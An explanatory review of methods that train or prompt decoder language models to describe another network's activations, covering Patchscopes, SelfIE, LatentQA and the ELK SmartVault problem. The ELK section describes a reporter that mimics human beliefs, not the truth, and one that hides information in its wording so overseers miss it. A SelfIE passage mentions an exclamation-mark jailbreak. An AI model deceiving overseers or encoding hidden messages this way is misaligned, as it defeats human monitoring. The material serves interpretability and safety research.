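# Training decoder models to translate another network's activations into natural language

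## What it means to translate activations into language

Activation verbalization is a group of methods in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. A language model such as Claude or Llama keeps its intermediate results as long lists of numbers called activations, which people can't read. Activation verbalization passes these numbers to a second language model, the decoder, which describes them in ordinary sentences. The early systems Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, used a language model without extra training. Most later ones, including LatentQA, Activation Oracles and natural language autoencoders, train the decoder for this task.

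Researchers hope to find out what a model has computed but not written, for instance that it represents the current conversation as a test. But a language model can produce fluent sentences about almost any input, so their fluency is not evidence that they are true.

### Activations and the residual stream

A model begins by cutting its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looking up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. That starting vector is the token's embedding. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer moves some information from earlier tokens to later ones, does some further computation on each token alone, and adds its results to what was already there:

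$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + (\text{what layer } \ell \text{ computes for token } i)$$

Each layer adds to the vector at each token position instead of overwriting it, so the vector is a running total, called the residual stream. The notion goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Layers communicate through the stream. For example, in the two models that *Talking Heads* examines, earlier layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token.

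An activation is the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a 200-token prompt produces 6,400 activations, or about 26 million numbers. Each number is also hard to interpret on its own. Under the superposition hypothesis, models pack more features into a vector than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and each number takes part in many of them.

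### Scores, single words and features

Researchers had ways of reading activations before they used language models to do it. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier. To test whether a model represents a statement as true, a researcher collects its activations $h$ on true and false statements, then fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is high for one group and low for the other. The probe gives a single score for a question the researcher had to choose beforehand.

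The logit lens takes the unembedding matrix, which is normally applied to the final layer's output, and applies it to an activation from the middle of the network to produce a ranking of single tokens. It takes almost no compute, but it is unreliable. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it gives no plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

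A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions $d_k$ and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of them, $h \approx \sum_k a_k d_k$, in which nearly all the weights $a_k$ are zero. Many of these directions, which researchers call features, match recognisable concepts, but training does not label them. A person or a model has to read the texts on which a direction is most active and work out what they share. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, repeat a warning from the OpenAI researchers who first automated this labelling: a label can predict a direction's activity well and still describe only something that correlates with what the direction does.

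Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder both express an activation as a weighted sum of items from a fixed vocabulary. A list like "Texas 0.8, capital 0.6, Dallas 0.5" leaves out how the items relate. The model may be computing the capital of the state that contains Dallas, or it may be correcting someone who thinks Dallas is the capital of Texas. A sentence can distinguish these two cases, but it can also be wrong in many more ways than a list can. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that simple linear tools presumably have less capacity to make things up.

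### Target model, injection, decoder

All these systems work in much the same way. A researcher runs the target model, the one under study, on some text and copies one or more of its activations. The decoder gets a separate prompt containing a placeholder. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) write prompts that give the layer number, then a question mark as the placeholder for each activation, then a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The researcher's code inserts the target's activation into the decoder's processing at the placeholder, a step called injection or patching. The decoder then generates text as usual.

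Groups differ on how to inject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues multiply the activation by a constant and put it where the placeholder's embedding would be, before the first layer. Karvonen and colleagues inject after the second layer, and they add instead of replacing:

$$h' = h + \|h\| \, \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

$h$ is the decoder's vector at the placeholder, and $v$ is the activation from the target. The formula rescales $v$ to the length of $h$, so activations from different layers have similar lengths when they enter the decoder.

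The decoder usually starts as a copy of the target model, which helps because the two then encode information in the same way. Decoders work poorly across model families. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained a Ministral decoder on activations from Llama 3 and tested it on the currencies of countries. Its accuracy rounded to zero, compared with 79% for a Llama decoder. Even a copy hasn't been trained to take a middle-layer vector in place of a word's embedding, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it produces nonsense without further training. The copy is therefore fine-tuned. Karvonen and colleagues do this with LoRA, an efficient method that freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones.

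### What a decoder can learn from

The systems differ most in their training signal. Patchscopes and SelfIE involve no training and rely on whatever ability the model already has to interpret its own vectors.

The most obvious way to train a decoder is with labels that come from the text. A researcher collects activations from passages with a known property, such as positive film reviews or chats whose system prompt told the assistant to act like a pirate, and trains the decoder to give the known answer. The researcher can also measure something about the target model, such as how its answer changes after an edit to the prompt, and train the decoder to predict the measurement. A third option is to train the decoder through reconstruction, where a second network uses only the decoder's description to produce an estimate $\hat h$ of the original activation $h$. The decoder's reward is $-\|h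 - \hat h\|^2$, which rises as $\hat h$ gets closer to $h$ and can be computed without a person's opinion about what $h$ means.

Labels written from the text describe the passage, though they can look like descriptions of the activation. The decoders in natural language autoencoders, for example, are trained on such labels before reconstruction training begins. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each snippet. One snippet, from a history of the Korean court, breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos", and Claude wrote in its label that the phrase requires the rest of the dynasty's name.

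Claude's guess is sensible, but it is based only on the snippet, so the label is a function $y(x)$ of the text $x$. Replacing the target model, or training a hidden goal into it, changes the activation $h(x)$ but not the label. The decoder learns to produce $y(x)$ from $h(x)$, and it can reach a perfect score by recovering enough of $x$ to write what Claude would have written. In that sense, it learns to imitate an outside reader's account of the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces biases they did not study carefully. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) had already made the general point about systems that learn to explain a model's decisions from explanations written by people. They wrote that such training encourages convincing explanations but does not guarantee that they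 are true of the model.

Imitation can still be useful. A model processing a passage on the Joseon dynasty presumably represents the Joseon dynasty, so the label will often be right about the activation as well as the text. Decoders can also generalise beyond their labels. Karvonen and colleagues report that theirs, trained largely on answers known from the text, can name facts that exist only in a target model's weights.

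The distinction between imitation and measurement is a little blurry, too. Karvonen and colleagues also train their decoder to predict the tokens just before or just after the activation's position. Those tokens are known, so no one has to interpret them. But rewarding a decoder for predicting the preceding tokens rewards it for recovering text, the same skill that lets it do well without learning anything else about the target.

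### The diamond and the camera

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, described the underlying problem in December 2021, before any of these decoders existed. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that operates the locks and machinery of the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond. At the AI's core is a predictor that takes in camera footage and a planned sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. People approve a plan if its predicted video looks good.

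Some plans produce a video that looks fine even though the diamond is gone. For example, a thief might put a screen in front of the camera and play footage of the untouched room on it. Christiano and colleagues argue that if the predictor forecasts that footage correctly, something in its internal state must reflect the tampering. So they add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's state and answers questions in words. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, including obvious tampering, and hope that its answers stay truthful in harder cases.

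Two very different reporters would make no errors in that training. The direct translator finds whatever in the predictor's state represents the diamond's location and puts it into words. The human simulator uses the predictor's state only to work out what the video shows, then answers with what a person watching that video would believe. They respond to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" as follows:

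| What happens | What the video shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and sticks a crooked photo over the lens | An obvious photo | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and plays flawless fake footage | Diamond on pedestal | Not reliable | No | Yes |

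The first three rows represent the training set. Both reporters have the same loss on it, so the loss doesn't favor either one. They differ only in the last row, which people would mislabel because they would watch the video and write "yes". If a few such cases got into the training set, the simulator would have a lower loss than the translator because it copies the human mistake.

Christiano and colleagues look for better labels but keep finding that a reporter could match them by simulating a human. For example, a person could operate the vault, trick the other people watching, and then label the video with what really happened. These labels would rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates an extremely careful viewer who checks for every trick a human could devise. That reporter would still miss a trick that relies on physics no human understands.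 This worst-case argument shows that the training signal permits the human simulator, but Christiano and colleagues write that it is not obvious which reporter gradient descent would find.

The same two possibilities apply to decoders, with the prompt in place of the video, the target model in place of the predictor and the decoder in place of the reporter. A decoder may put into words what the target represents, or it may recover the prompt from the activation and answer from the prompt alone, which is text inversion. In an example from Li and colleagues, the target model reads about someone named Alice and the decoder has to name her country of origin. The decoder might get the country from the target's activations, or it might get only the text from them and fill in the country from its own knowledge of Alice. The second route involves no human observer, but it fails for the reason given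 in *clarifying what elk is trying to achieve*, a reply to the 2021 report. The human simulator is only one example of a reporter that learns to reason on its own instead of looking at the predictor.

The parallel is not exact, because the reporter in the vault example has access to everything the predictor has computed, while a decoder often gets a single vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this leaves the decoder less able to add inferences of its own.

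Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a prize contest for solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and received 197 proposals. Several anticipated reconstruction training by proposing to reward the reporter when its answers help another model guess the predictor's activations. The objection in the Center's *ELK prize results* is that the reporter could hide information in its phrasing, using a code that the other model learns but human readers would miss.

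### Plausible, informative, predictive, faithful

A description of an activation can be good in several ways, which are easy to confuse. It is plausible if it seems logical and coherent to its readers, whether or not it is correct. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives this definition. A description is informative if it has enough detail to distinguish this activation from others. It is predictive if people who have it forecast the model's behaviour better than people who don't. This comparison matters because some behaviour is easy to forecast without a description, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) builds it into its measure. Following Šekrst and Geld, a description is faithful if what it says about the activation is true, including the activation's role in the model's behaviour.

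Any one of these can fail while the other three hold. Suppose a user writes in plain English, and the description is that the model represents the user as a Russian speaker and will reply in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got descriptions much like this from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which did then reply in Russian, even though most readers would dismiss such a description as implausible.

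The description "The model is about to refuse this request" may be convincing, true and an excellent predictor of the model's output, but it gives little information about a particular activation because it fits every activation that comes before a refusal. A description can also be convincing, true and informative without helping to predict the output. Suppose a prompt asks for 36 + 59, one activation holds the last digit of the sum, and a later layer combines that digit with a rough estimate of the sum's size. A description that gets all of this right doesn't improve a reader's prediction, since anyone who can add already expects the model to answer 95.

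Šekrst and Geld illustrate faithfulness with a description in two halves. The first half links a state to words such as "unfortunately" or "sorry", and the second explains that state as the model's decision to break bad news gently. If the state only registers apologetic wording, the description is still plausible, picks out the right state, and lets a reader correctly predict a gentle reply. But the reply is just as gentle when the state is switched off, so the second half of the description is false.

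Suppressing or swapping a model's internal features is also the most direct test of faithfulness. Šekrst and Geld use an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude Haiku 3.5 as their benchmark. The prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, the swap should have changed nothing. Tests like this take a lot of human effort for each prompt, so researchers mostly use easier proxies. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, the proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary.

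Prediction is one such proxy, and researchers disagree about how much it proves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses it to measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against the similar practice of judging explanations by how well people perform with them. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People do better with this system because the highlighting looks sensible only when the answer is right, but the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. A test that asks people to predict behaviour on new inputs is harder for an unfaithful explanation to pass, though the apologetic state above would probably pass it. Jacovi and Goldberg also think it is a mistake to demand perfect faithfulness. An explanation only approximates the process it describes, so a determined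 critic will always find an input where the two differ. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

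## Reading activations without training, with Patchscopes and SelfIE

In early 2024, two groups published nearly the same idea. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) and *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) both insert one of an off-the-shelf language model's own activations into a prompt that calls for an explanation, and the model then writes one. *SelfIE* builds on a chat model's ability to summarise any passage in its prompt, replacing the passage with an activation vector.

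Reading activations without training requires no labels, so it avoids the problems with labels written from the text. But it also doesn't penalise the decoder for a wrong description.

### The parts of a patch

A patch takes two runs. In one, the target model $M$ processes a source prompt $S$, and the researcher copies the activation $h_i^{\ell}$ from token position $i$ and layer $\ell$. In the other, the decoder $M^*$ processes a different prompt $T$, which has a placeholder at position $i^*$. When the computation reaches layer $\ell^*$, the researcher's code overwrites the placeholder's vector:

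$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

The layers above $\ell^*$ then run on the new vector, and the decoder continues the text. The mapping $f$ usually leaves the vector unchanged, but it can also be a fitted linear function, which helps when the two models differ. In most of the experiments, the model decodes its own vectors.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues call $T$ the target prompt, $\ell^*$ the target layer and $M^*$ the target model, because the vector is inserted there. The last term can be confusing, since Karvonen and colleagues, among others, use "target model" for the network under study.

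Only the vector is copied from the source prompt, so anything specific to that prompt in the decoder's output must have come through the vector. But the decoder's remaining layers can add knowledge that was not in the vector, as they might with Alice's country of origin. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the information can be decoded from the vector with the help of the decoder's computation.

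### Two prompts

The decoder's output depends on its prompt. The token identity prompt is a short list of random tokens, each followed by an arrow and a copy of itself, such as "cat → cat; blue → blue; ?". This pattern encourages the decoder to output the token that the vector at the question mark represents. Suppose the source prompt is "The capital of France is" and the researcher copies the last position's activation from layer 20 to the question mark. If the decoder's next token is "Paris", the model had in effect computed its answer by layer 20.

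The entity description prompt is designed to elicit a phrase instead of a token. It contains three examples, including "Syria: Country in the Middle East" and "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", and ends with "x". Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on LLaMA, on the name "Diana, Princess of Wales", copied the activation at the final token, "Wales", and used it to replace the activation at "x" in the same layer. The decoder wrote "Country in the United Kingdom" when the activation came from layer 1 or 2. It described a title held by queens at layer 4 and the title of the Prince of Wales's wife at layer 5, and it named Diana at layer 6. The model apparently takes about six layers to combine the full name at the last token.

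### Older methods as special cases

With a suitable choice of settings, several earlier methods turn out to be patches as well. Take the logit lens. If the vector goes into the decoder's final layer, with $f$ as the identity, then only the unembedding matrix $W_U$ is left to run:

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U\, h_i^{\ell})$$

This is exactly the logit lens, and the decoder prompt has no effect because no layer remains in which the vector could interact with it. The tuned lens is the same patch with an $f$ trained to turn middle-layer vectors into final-layer ones. Causal tracing finds which activations matter to an answer by patching a clean activation into a run on a noisy copy of the source prompt. Setting $f(h)=0$ gives methods that delete part of the computation. Probes don't fit the scheme because they use a separate classifier.

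The notation is useful because it shows which combinations nobody had tried, though Ghandeharioun and colleagues don't count the notation itself as a contribution. Most earlier work had used the same prompt and the same model for both source and target.

### What Patchscopes recovered

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested how early in a model's layers the token identity prompt could reveal the model's next token. They used four models of 6 to 13 billion parameters and 2,000 passages from the Pile, a large text collection, and counted how often the decoder's top token matched the model's own prediction. From layer 10 upward, the identity prompt beat the logit lens and the tuned lens in every model, with gains of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22, even though the tuned lens was trained on 10,000 passages. Every method did worse in the first ten layers. Some of the prompt's advantage probably comes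 from extra computation, since a vector that enters the decoder at layer 20 still passes through all the layers above it, while the two lenses skip the remaining layers.

The second experiment compared the decoder with probes on factual and commonsense questions. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, processed a sentence that mentioned, for example, the United States. The researchers copied the activation at "States" into the position of x in a prompt like "The largest city in x" and checked whether "New York City" appeared in the next 20 tokens. Across 12 types of question and 1,453 examples, the untrained decoder did significantly better than a trained probe on six types, worse on one, and about the same on five.

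| Question | Probe | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Company's CEO | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| Country's currency | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| Outside colour of a fruit | 35.5% | 71.0% |
| Position an athlete plays | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| Category of an object | 65.6% | 54.8% |

The comparison favours the decoder in a few ways. The decoder is counted as correct if any choice of $\ell^*$ gives the right answer, while the probe gets only one attempt. The probes also had little training data, with fewer than 40 examples for half of the questions, and a probe can't predict a CEO who never appears in its training set. Finally, Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only the facts that GPT-J could already recall, so the decoder could succeed by text inversion, which here means recovering "United States" from the vector and then recalling the fact from its own weights. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports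 the same confound for trained decoders. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer doesn't mean the vector explicitly encodes the fact.

They then applied the entity description prompt to the 200 most popular and 200 least popular names in PopQA, a set of trivia questions, and compared the output with short descriptions from Wikipedia. Similarity rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell, and it was much lower for obscure names. The example of Paris Hilton in Vicuna 13B shows both the rise and the fall:

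| Layer | Decoder's output | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "y: a type of pasta" | Rigatoni, from the token "ton" |
| 2 | "Hotels: American multinational hospitality company" | Hilton Hotels |
| 3 | "Hotel chain founded by Conrad Hilton" | Hilton Hotels |
| 5–6 | "Socialite and television personality" | Paris Hilton |
| 7 | "Placeholder for a variable or concept" | The "x" in the decoder prompt |
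| 10 | "x is a placeholder" | The "x" in the decoder prompt |

The last two rows are more likely due to an artefact that Ghandeharioun and colleagues call placeholder contamination than to the model losing information about Paris Hilton after layer 6. A patch at layer 10 leaves the ordinary vectors for "x" in place at layers 1 to 9. Later tokens can still attend to those vectors when the decoder writes its description, so the decoder describes its own prompt.

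I would trust the early rows more, and they are the kind of result that older tools couldn't deliver.

Models also differ in how they resolve names. Vicuna's activations represent the Smithsonian museums before they represent the actor Will Smith, while those of Pythia, another open model, first represent the gunmaker Smith & Wesson.

A stronger model can sometimes interpret a weaker model's activations. Ghandeharioun and colleagues passed activations from Vicuna 7B to Vicuna 13B through a fitted linear mapping, and the resulting descriptions were generally closer to Wikipedia's than the 7B model's descriptions of its own activations. The method helped little with Pythia, because the smaller model already gave better descriptions than the larger one. These tests only paired models from the same family.

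The last experiment used patching to correct a model's reasoning. Vicuna 13B may be able to name Microsoft as the creator of Visual Basic, and to name Microsoft's CEO, yet fail on "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". The method processes "the company that created Visual Basic Script" separately, copies the activation at its end, and patches it into the last position of "The current CEO of". On 46 such questions, Vicuna answered 19.57% correctly without help, 35.71% when told to think step by step, and 50% with the patch. This is better evidence than a fluent description, since the copied activation must carry information the model can use. But the 50% score is generous, because a question counts as correct if the patch works for any pair of layers, and a 40-layer model has 1,600 pairs. The step-by-step baseline was also limited to 20 tokens of reasoning. Ghandeharioun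 and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept and note that the patch relies on knowing how each question splits into two.

### SelfIE's prompt and relevance score

Chen and colleagues worked with LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, a much larger model with 80 layers. Their interpretation prompt puts five copies of the placeholder in a row where a user's message would go, and begins the assistant's reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". Their code writes the activation over all five copies at layer 3, whichever layer it came from, and the model finishes the sentence.

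Models tend to keep writing after they have run out of things to report. If the output is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the vector might hold the whole statement or just the mountain. Chen and colleagues therefore score each output token $t_i$ by how much the vector $h$ raises its probability, given the interpretation prompt $I$ and the tokens written so far:

$$\text{relevance}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

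"Everest" would be very unlikely without the vector, so it should score high. "Attraction" is a natural word after "a popular tourist" with or without the vector, so it should score near zero. The score detects padding but not false descriptions that the vector happened to trigger.

To test the decoder against known answers, Chen and colleagues used TextWorld, which generates small text-based games. The model reads a description of a room and a series of actions, and the decoder has to choose, for example, whether the wooden door is open or closed. It was right 60% to 80% of the time over 3,400 samples, with better results from later layers. That matched a linear probe trained on 100 examples, which is respectable for a method with no training, though guessing between two options would be right about half the time.

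Chen and colleagues also used SelfIE to trace how the model arrives at an answer. In one trace, an attack prompt containing a string of exclamation marks gets the model to explain something harmful. According to the decoder's descriptions, early layers represent urgency, later layers represent a user in crisis, and the model complies to avoid aggression. In another trace, the model's one-word answer to a trolley problem seems to come from conforming to majority opinion. These explanations are plausible, but Chen and colleagues did not check the motives independently. As with the apologetic state in Šekrst and Geld's example, the activation may represent a tone, and the motive of avoiding aggression may come from the decoder.

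### Editing a model through its descriptions

Chen and colleagues did test their readings indirectly, by using them to change the model. In supervised control, the researcher picks a vector $v$ that SelfIE describes in the desired way and adjusts one layer's weights until the layer produces $v$ in place of its usual output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(v - f_\theta(h^{\ell-1})_i\right)^2$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the layer, with weights $\theta$, and $h^{\ell-1}$ is its input. Only that layer needs gradients, so an edit takes seconds or minutes.

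On 844 facts that the model originally got right, supervised control changed the answer to a chosen false one in 58.4% of cases, and in 36.1% when the question was reworded. ROME, an established editing method, did so in 51.0% and 33.3%, though memory or compute limits confined it to the last five layers. ROME damaged unrelated facts slightly less.

A more open-ended edit targeted the model's moral preferences. The prompts described a dilemma and told the model to value humans above aliens, which it did in all 100 test scenarios. Chen and colleagues then used a single example to edit layer 6, moving its output toward a vector that SelfIE described in terms of equality. After this edit, the model treated the two species equally in 96 scenarios, compared with only one after an edit with a randomly chosen vector. The comparison shows that the description helped to pick out a vector with the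 intended effect.

Reinforcement control dispenses with the desired vector. A judge reads SelfIE's description of a layer's output $\tilde h$ and gives a reward $R$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and the layer's weights then change to lower

$$\mathcal{L} = -R \cdot \frac{\tilde h^{\top}\, \text{sg}(\tilde h)}{\|\text{sg}(\tilde h)\|^2}$$

The symbol sg means that the optimiser treats the vector inside it as a constant. With a reward of $-1$, the update pushes the layer's output away from its current direction, and with $+1$ it pushes the output further along that direction. Chen and colleagues applied this to layer 15, using a single question about how to build a Molotov cocktail. LLaMA itself judged whether a description mentioned harmful objects. An attack prompt had drawn harmful answers to 89.06% of 388 other requests, and after eight updates this fell to 4.4%. The model still answered correctly on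 95.85% of the 844 facts.

The drop is large, but it is weaker evidence about the descriptions than the alien experiment is. A description only has to correlate with harmful requests for the method to work, and Chen and colleagues report no run with random rewards. They also measured the effect on only one attack template.

### Why an untrained model can do this at all

LLaMA and Vicuna were not trained to interpret a middle-layer vector inserted at layer 3. Chen and colleagues hypothesise that they can still partly do so because every layer adds to the same running total, the residual stream, and so the layers share a common way of representing information. The prompt then presents the interpretation as a task the model already knows how to do, such as copying a token or summarising a message.

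The vector also has to enter at an early enough layer, because only the layers above the injection point can move its information from the placeholder to the position where the decoder is writing. In TextWorld, SelfIE generally did better when the vector entered before layer 20 than when it entered later.

The 70B version of LLaMA 2 was also more accurate than the 7B and 13B versions, mostly because it followed the instruction to choose between the two options more often. The 7B version ignored that instruction in 27.17% of cases, the 13B version in 17.68%, and the 70B version in 3.84%. When Chen and colleagues dropped those replies, all three models were about equally accurate.

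### Layer, scale, wording and habit

The result depends on both the layer the activation comes from and the layer it enters. In GPT-J, attributes such as a country's currency were harder to extract from late layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues think this is because late activations shift toward predicting the next token. A failed reading at a late layer such as layer 25 is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the information.

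The length of the injected vector causes more trouble. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) used Gemma 2B, without further training, to describe directions that a sparse autoencoder had found in it. A direction has no natural length, so they had to choose one. Vectors that were too short produced contradictory explanations, and vectors that were too long produced generic ones, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". The best length varied from one direction to the next.

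They tried to find the best scale automatically by combining two measurements: how similar the decoder's internal state at the end of the prompt is to the original feature, and how uncertain the decoder is about the first word of its answer. The combination often, but not always, ranked the best scale in its top three. In a manual check of 100 features where the untrained decoder disagreed with existing labels, only the decoder was right on 33 and only the label on 9 under lenient grading. Under strict grading, the counts were 20 and 21. The existing labels were a weak baseline because GPT-3.5 had written them from only a few example texts.

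Jacobi and Niv (2025), in *Superscopes*, found the same problem with what a single layer adds to the stream. For "Wales" in Diana's title, Patchscopes described one such addition as "Tesla, Car Company". Multiplying the vector by a constant changed the description to "Royalty Title of a Woman". They conclude that the signal had been too weak, and note that too much amplification distorts it. Part of their evidence is that the new description makes sense given the prompt, but a person who tries many scales and keeps the sensible answer can end up choosing the one they expected.

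*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case. A feature in Llama 3.3 70B responds to code that defines event handlers, the functions a program runs in response to events such as mouse clicks. The untrained decoder described it at scale 1 as "a small hill or mound of earth", at scale 2 as a device that detects and reports an event, and at scale 3 as a formal meeting. The second description is at least close. Pepper and colleagues admit that they cherry-picked the example, but all three descriptions are equally fluent, and someone who saw only the first would have no reason to doubt it. SelfIE's relevance score might not help, because the injected vector may well have caused the wrong description.

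A prompt's wording affects the answer because it implies what kind of answer is expected. Asking for the meaning of a word produces a dictionary definition. When Kharlapenko and colleagues did this for a feature that responds to words starting with "Char", they got "a give or gift", presumably from "charity". Asking the model to repeat the word four times gave a closer answer. The placeholder also affects the answer. A commenter on *Self-explaining SAE features* found that at high scales the explanations drifted toward letters of the alphabet because the placeholder was the letter X, and got more consistent results with a token that stands for unreadable text.

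All of this stems from the decoder's tendency to complete text plausibly. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a key limitation of Patchscopes is that the injected vector can push the decoder into states unlike those it encountered in training. Its output is then hard to predict, though it will probably still be fluent English.

### Patchscopes and SelfIE as baselines

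These results are from 2024, on models that are now old, and later papers mostly use both methods as untrained baselines. Karvonen and colleagues compare their trained decoders with Patchscopes, and *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) does the same with SelfIE, using different prompts for base and chat models. Karvonen and colleagues also describe an auditing tool that combines Patchscopes with steering and needs about 100 runs to tune the steering strength.

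The most detailed figures come from Pepper and colleagues. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to tell them about each of roughly 50,000 Wikipedia topics, took an activation from layer 19, subtracted the average over topics, and had the same model describe the result. Without training, and with six tries at different scales, the decoder produced a description closest to the right topic 1.3% of the time. The method also did poorly with larger models. In the Qwen 2.5 family, from 7B to 72B, the right topic was among the 100 nearest to the description less than 2% of the time.

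The untrained decoder did better at naming intermediate steps that a model doesn't write out. Given "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", a model can answer "Athens" without writing "Plato". The decoder mentioned the missing name for 56.4% of 500 such prompts. But Pepper and colleagues sampled ten descriptions at every layer and token, and counted a single mention anywhere as a success. Among the successful prompts, the name appeared in only about 0.4% of the descriptions, so someone who didn't already know the name would have had trouble finding it.

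These numbers look much worse than the 2024 ones, probably in large part because the vectors differ. Ghandeharioun and colleagues mostly took the activation at the last token of a name and inserted it at the layer it came from. Pepper and colleagues took an averaged difference at the end of a chat prompt and inserted it before the first layer, where the decoder normally receives word embeddings.

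They also learned a small correction to the activations while keeping the model frozen. The correction, $f(h) = \alpha h + b$, multiplies every activation by the same number $\alpha$ and adds the same vector $b$. It has only 4,097 learned numbers, but it raised the success rate on Wikipedia topics from 1.3% to 79.4%. About 85% of the improvement in training loss came from $b$. Some of that improvement is style, because $b$ alone makes the decoder write generic descriptions that resemble the training labels. But $b$ is the same for every activation, so it can't supply the topic of any particular one. That information must have been in the activation already, in a form the untrained decoder could almost use.

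## LatentQA, a decoder trained on question-and-answer pairs

Patchscopes and SelfIE give a model activation vectors without training it to interpret them. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) add this training by fine-tuning a copy of the target model on thousands of examples, each of which pairs activations with a question and an answer. The first version of the work appeared in December 2024.

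LatentQA is a task in which a system receives activations (also called latents) and any plain-language question about them, and answers in plain language. The task is modelled on VisualQA, in which a system answers questions about an image. Pan and colleagues count Patchscopes and SelfIE as LatentQA systems because the task doesn't require training. They call their own training method Latent Interpretation Tuning, or LIT. Other papers often use "LatentQA" for the trained decoder as well.

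Unlike a probe, a decoder of this kind doesn't have to be retrained for each new question. But training it requires a dataset of activations paired with descriptions, and nobody knows the correct description of an activation.

### From an instruction to a label

Pan and colleagues get around this by giving the target model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, that puts it into a state they think they can describe. They then use the instruction to write the description. Without an instruction, most prompts produce nothing worth describing. For example, a model asked for the colour of the sky answers in its default style.

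Each example starts with an instruction (the control), followed by a user's message (the stimulus) and the assistant's reply (the completion). Of the 16,732 examples, 4,670 have controls with goals, 3,359 have controls with personas, and 8,703 have controls that only supply information, such as a fact about the 1996 Olympics.

OpenAI's o1-preview wrote most of the training data. Pan and colleagues wrote some initial controls by hand, and o1 generated more, then expanded each control into a dialogue. The user's message had to give the assistant a chance to follow the control without hinting at it. If the assistant's goal was to pose a paradox, for example, the user couldn't mention a love of brain teasers. Finally, o1 used the control and the dialogue to write questions and answers about the assistant, some describing its behaviour and others covering what the control implies for a new situation.

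In one example, the control asks for "a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in the next reply. The user is thinking about setting ambitious goals but feels hesitant. The assistant says to aim high, and boasts that it surpassed its own last goal without breaking a sweat. This dialogue yields three kinds of training data (the wording here is condensed):

| Activations come from | Question | Label |
|---|---|---|
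| The control | How does the assistant craft its responses? | With brief touches of self-assured victory |
| The user's message | How will the model talk about past difficulties? | With superiority and ease, as if overcoming them were second nature |
| The user's message and the reply | What should the model say about realistic expectations? | That others may need them, but extraordinary outcomes are its norm |

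### Why the segment matters

The residual stream is a running total, so the activation at the word "hubris" still contains the embedding of "hubris". A decoder that receives the control's activations can pick out such words and rephrase them, which teaches it little about the model's state. In the last two rows of the table, Pan and colleagues therefore mask the control. The target model still processes the control, but the decoder only receives activations from later tokens. Any information about hubris in the activations of the user's message must have come through attention, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones.

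The decoder often failed to generalise in early experiments without such precautions. Pan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the masking, the mix of segments and better control-following, but they don't report how much each contributed.

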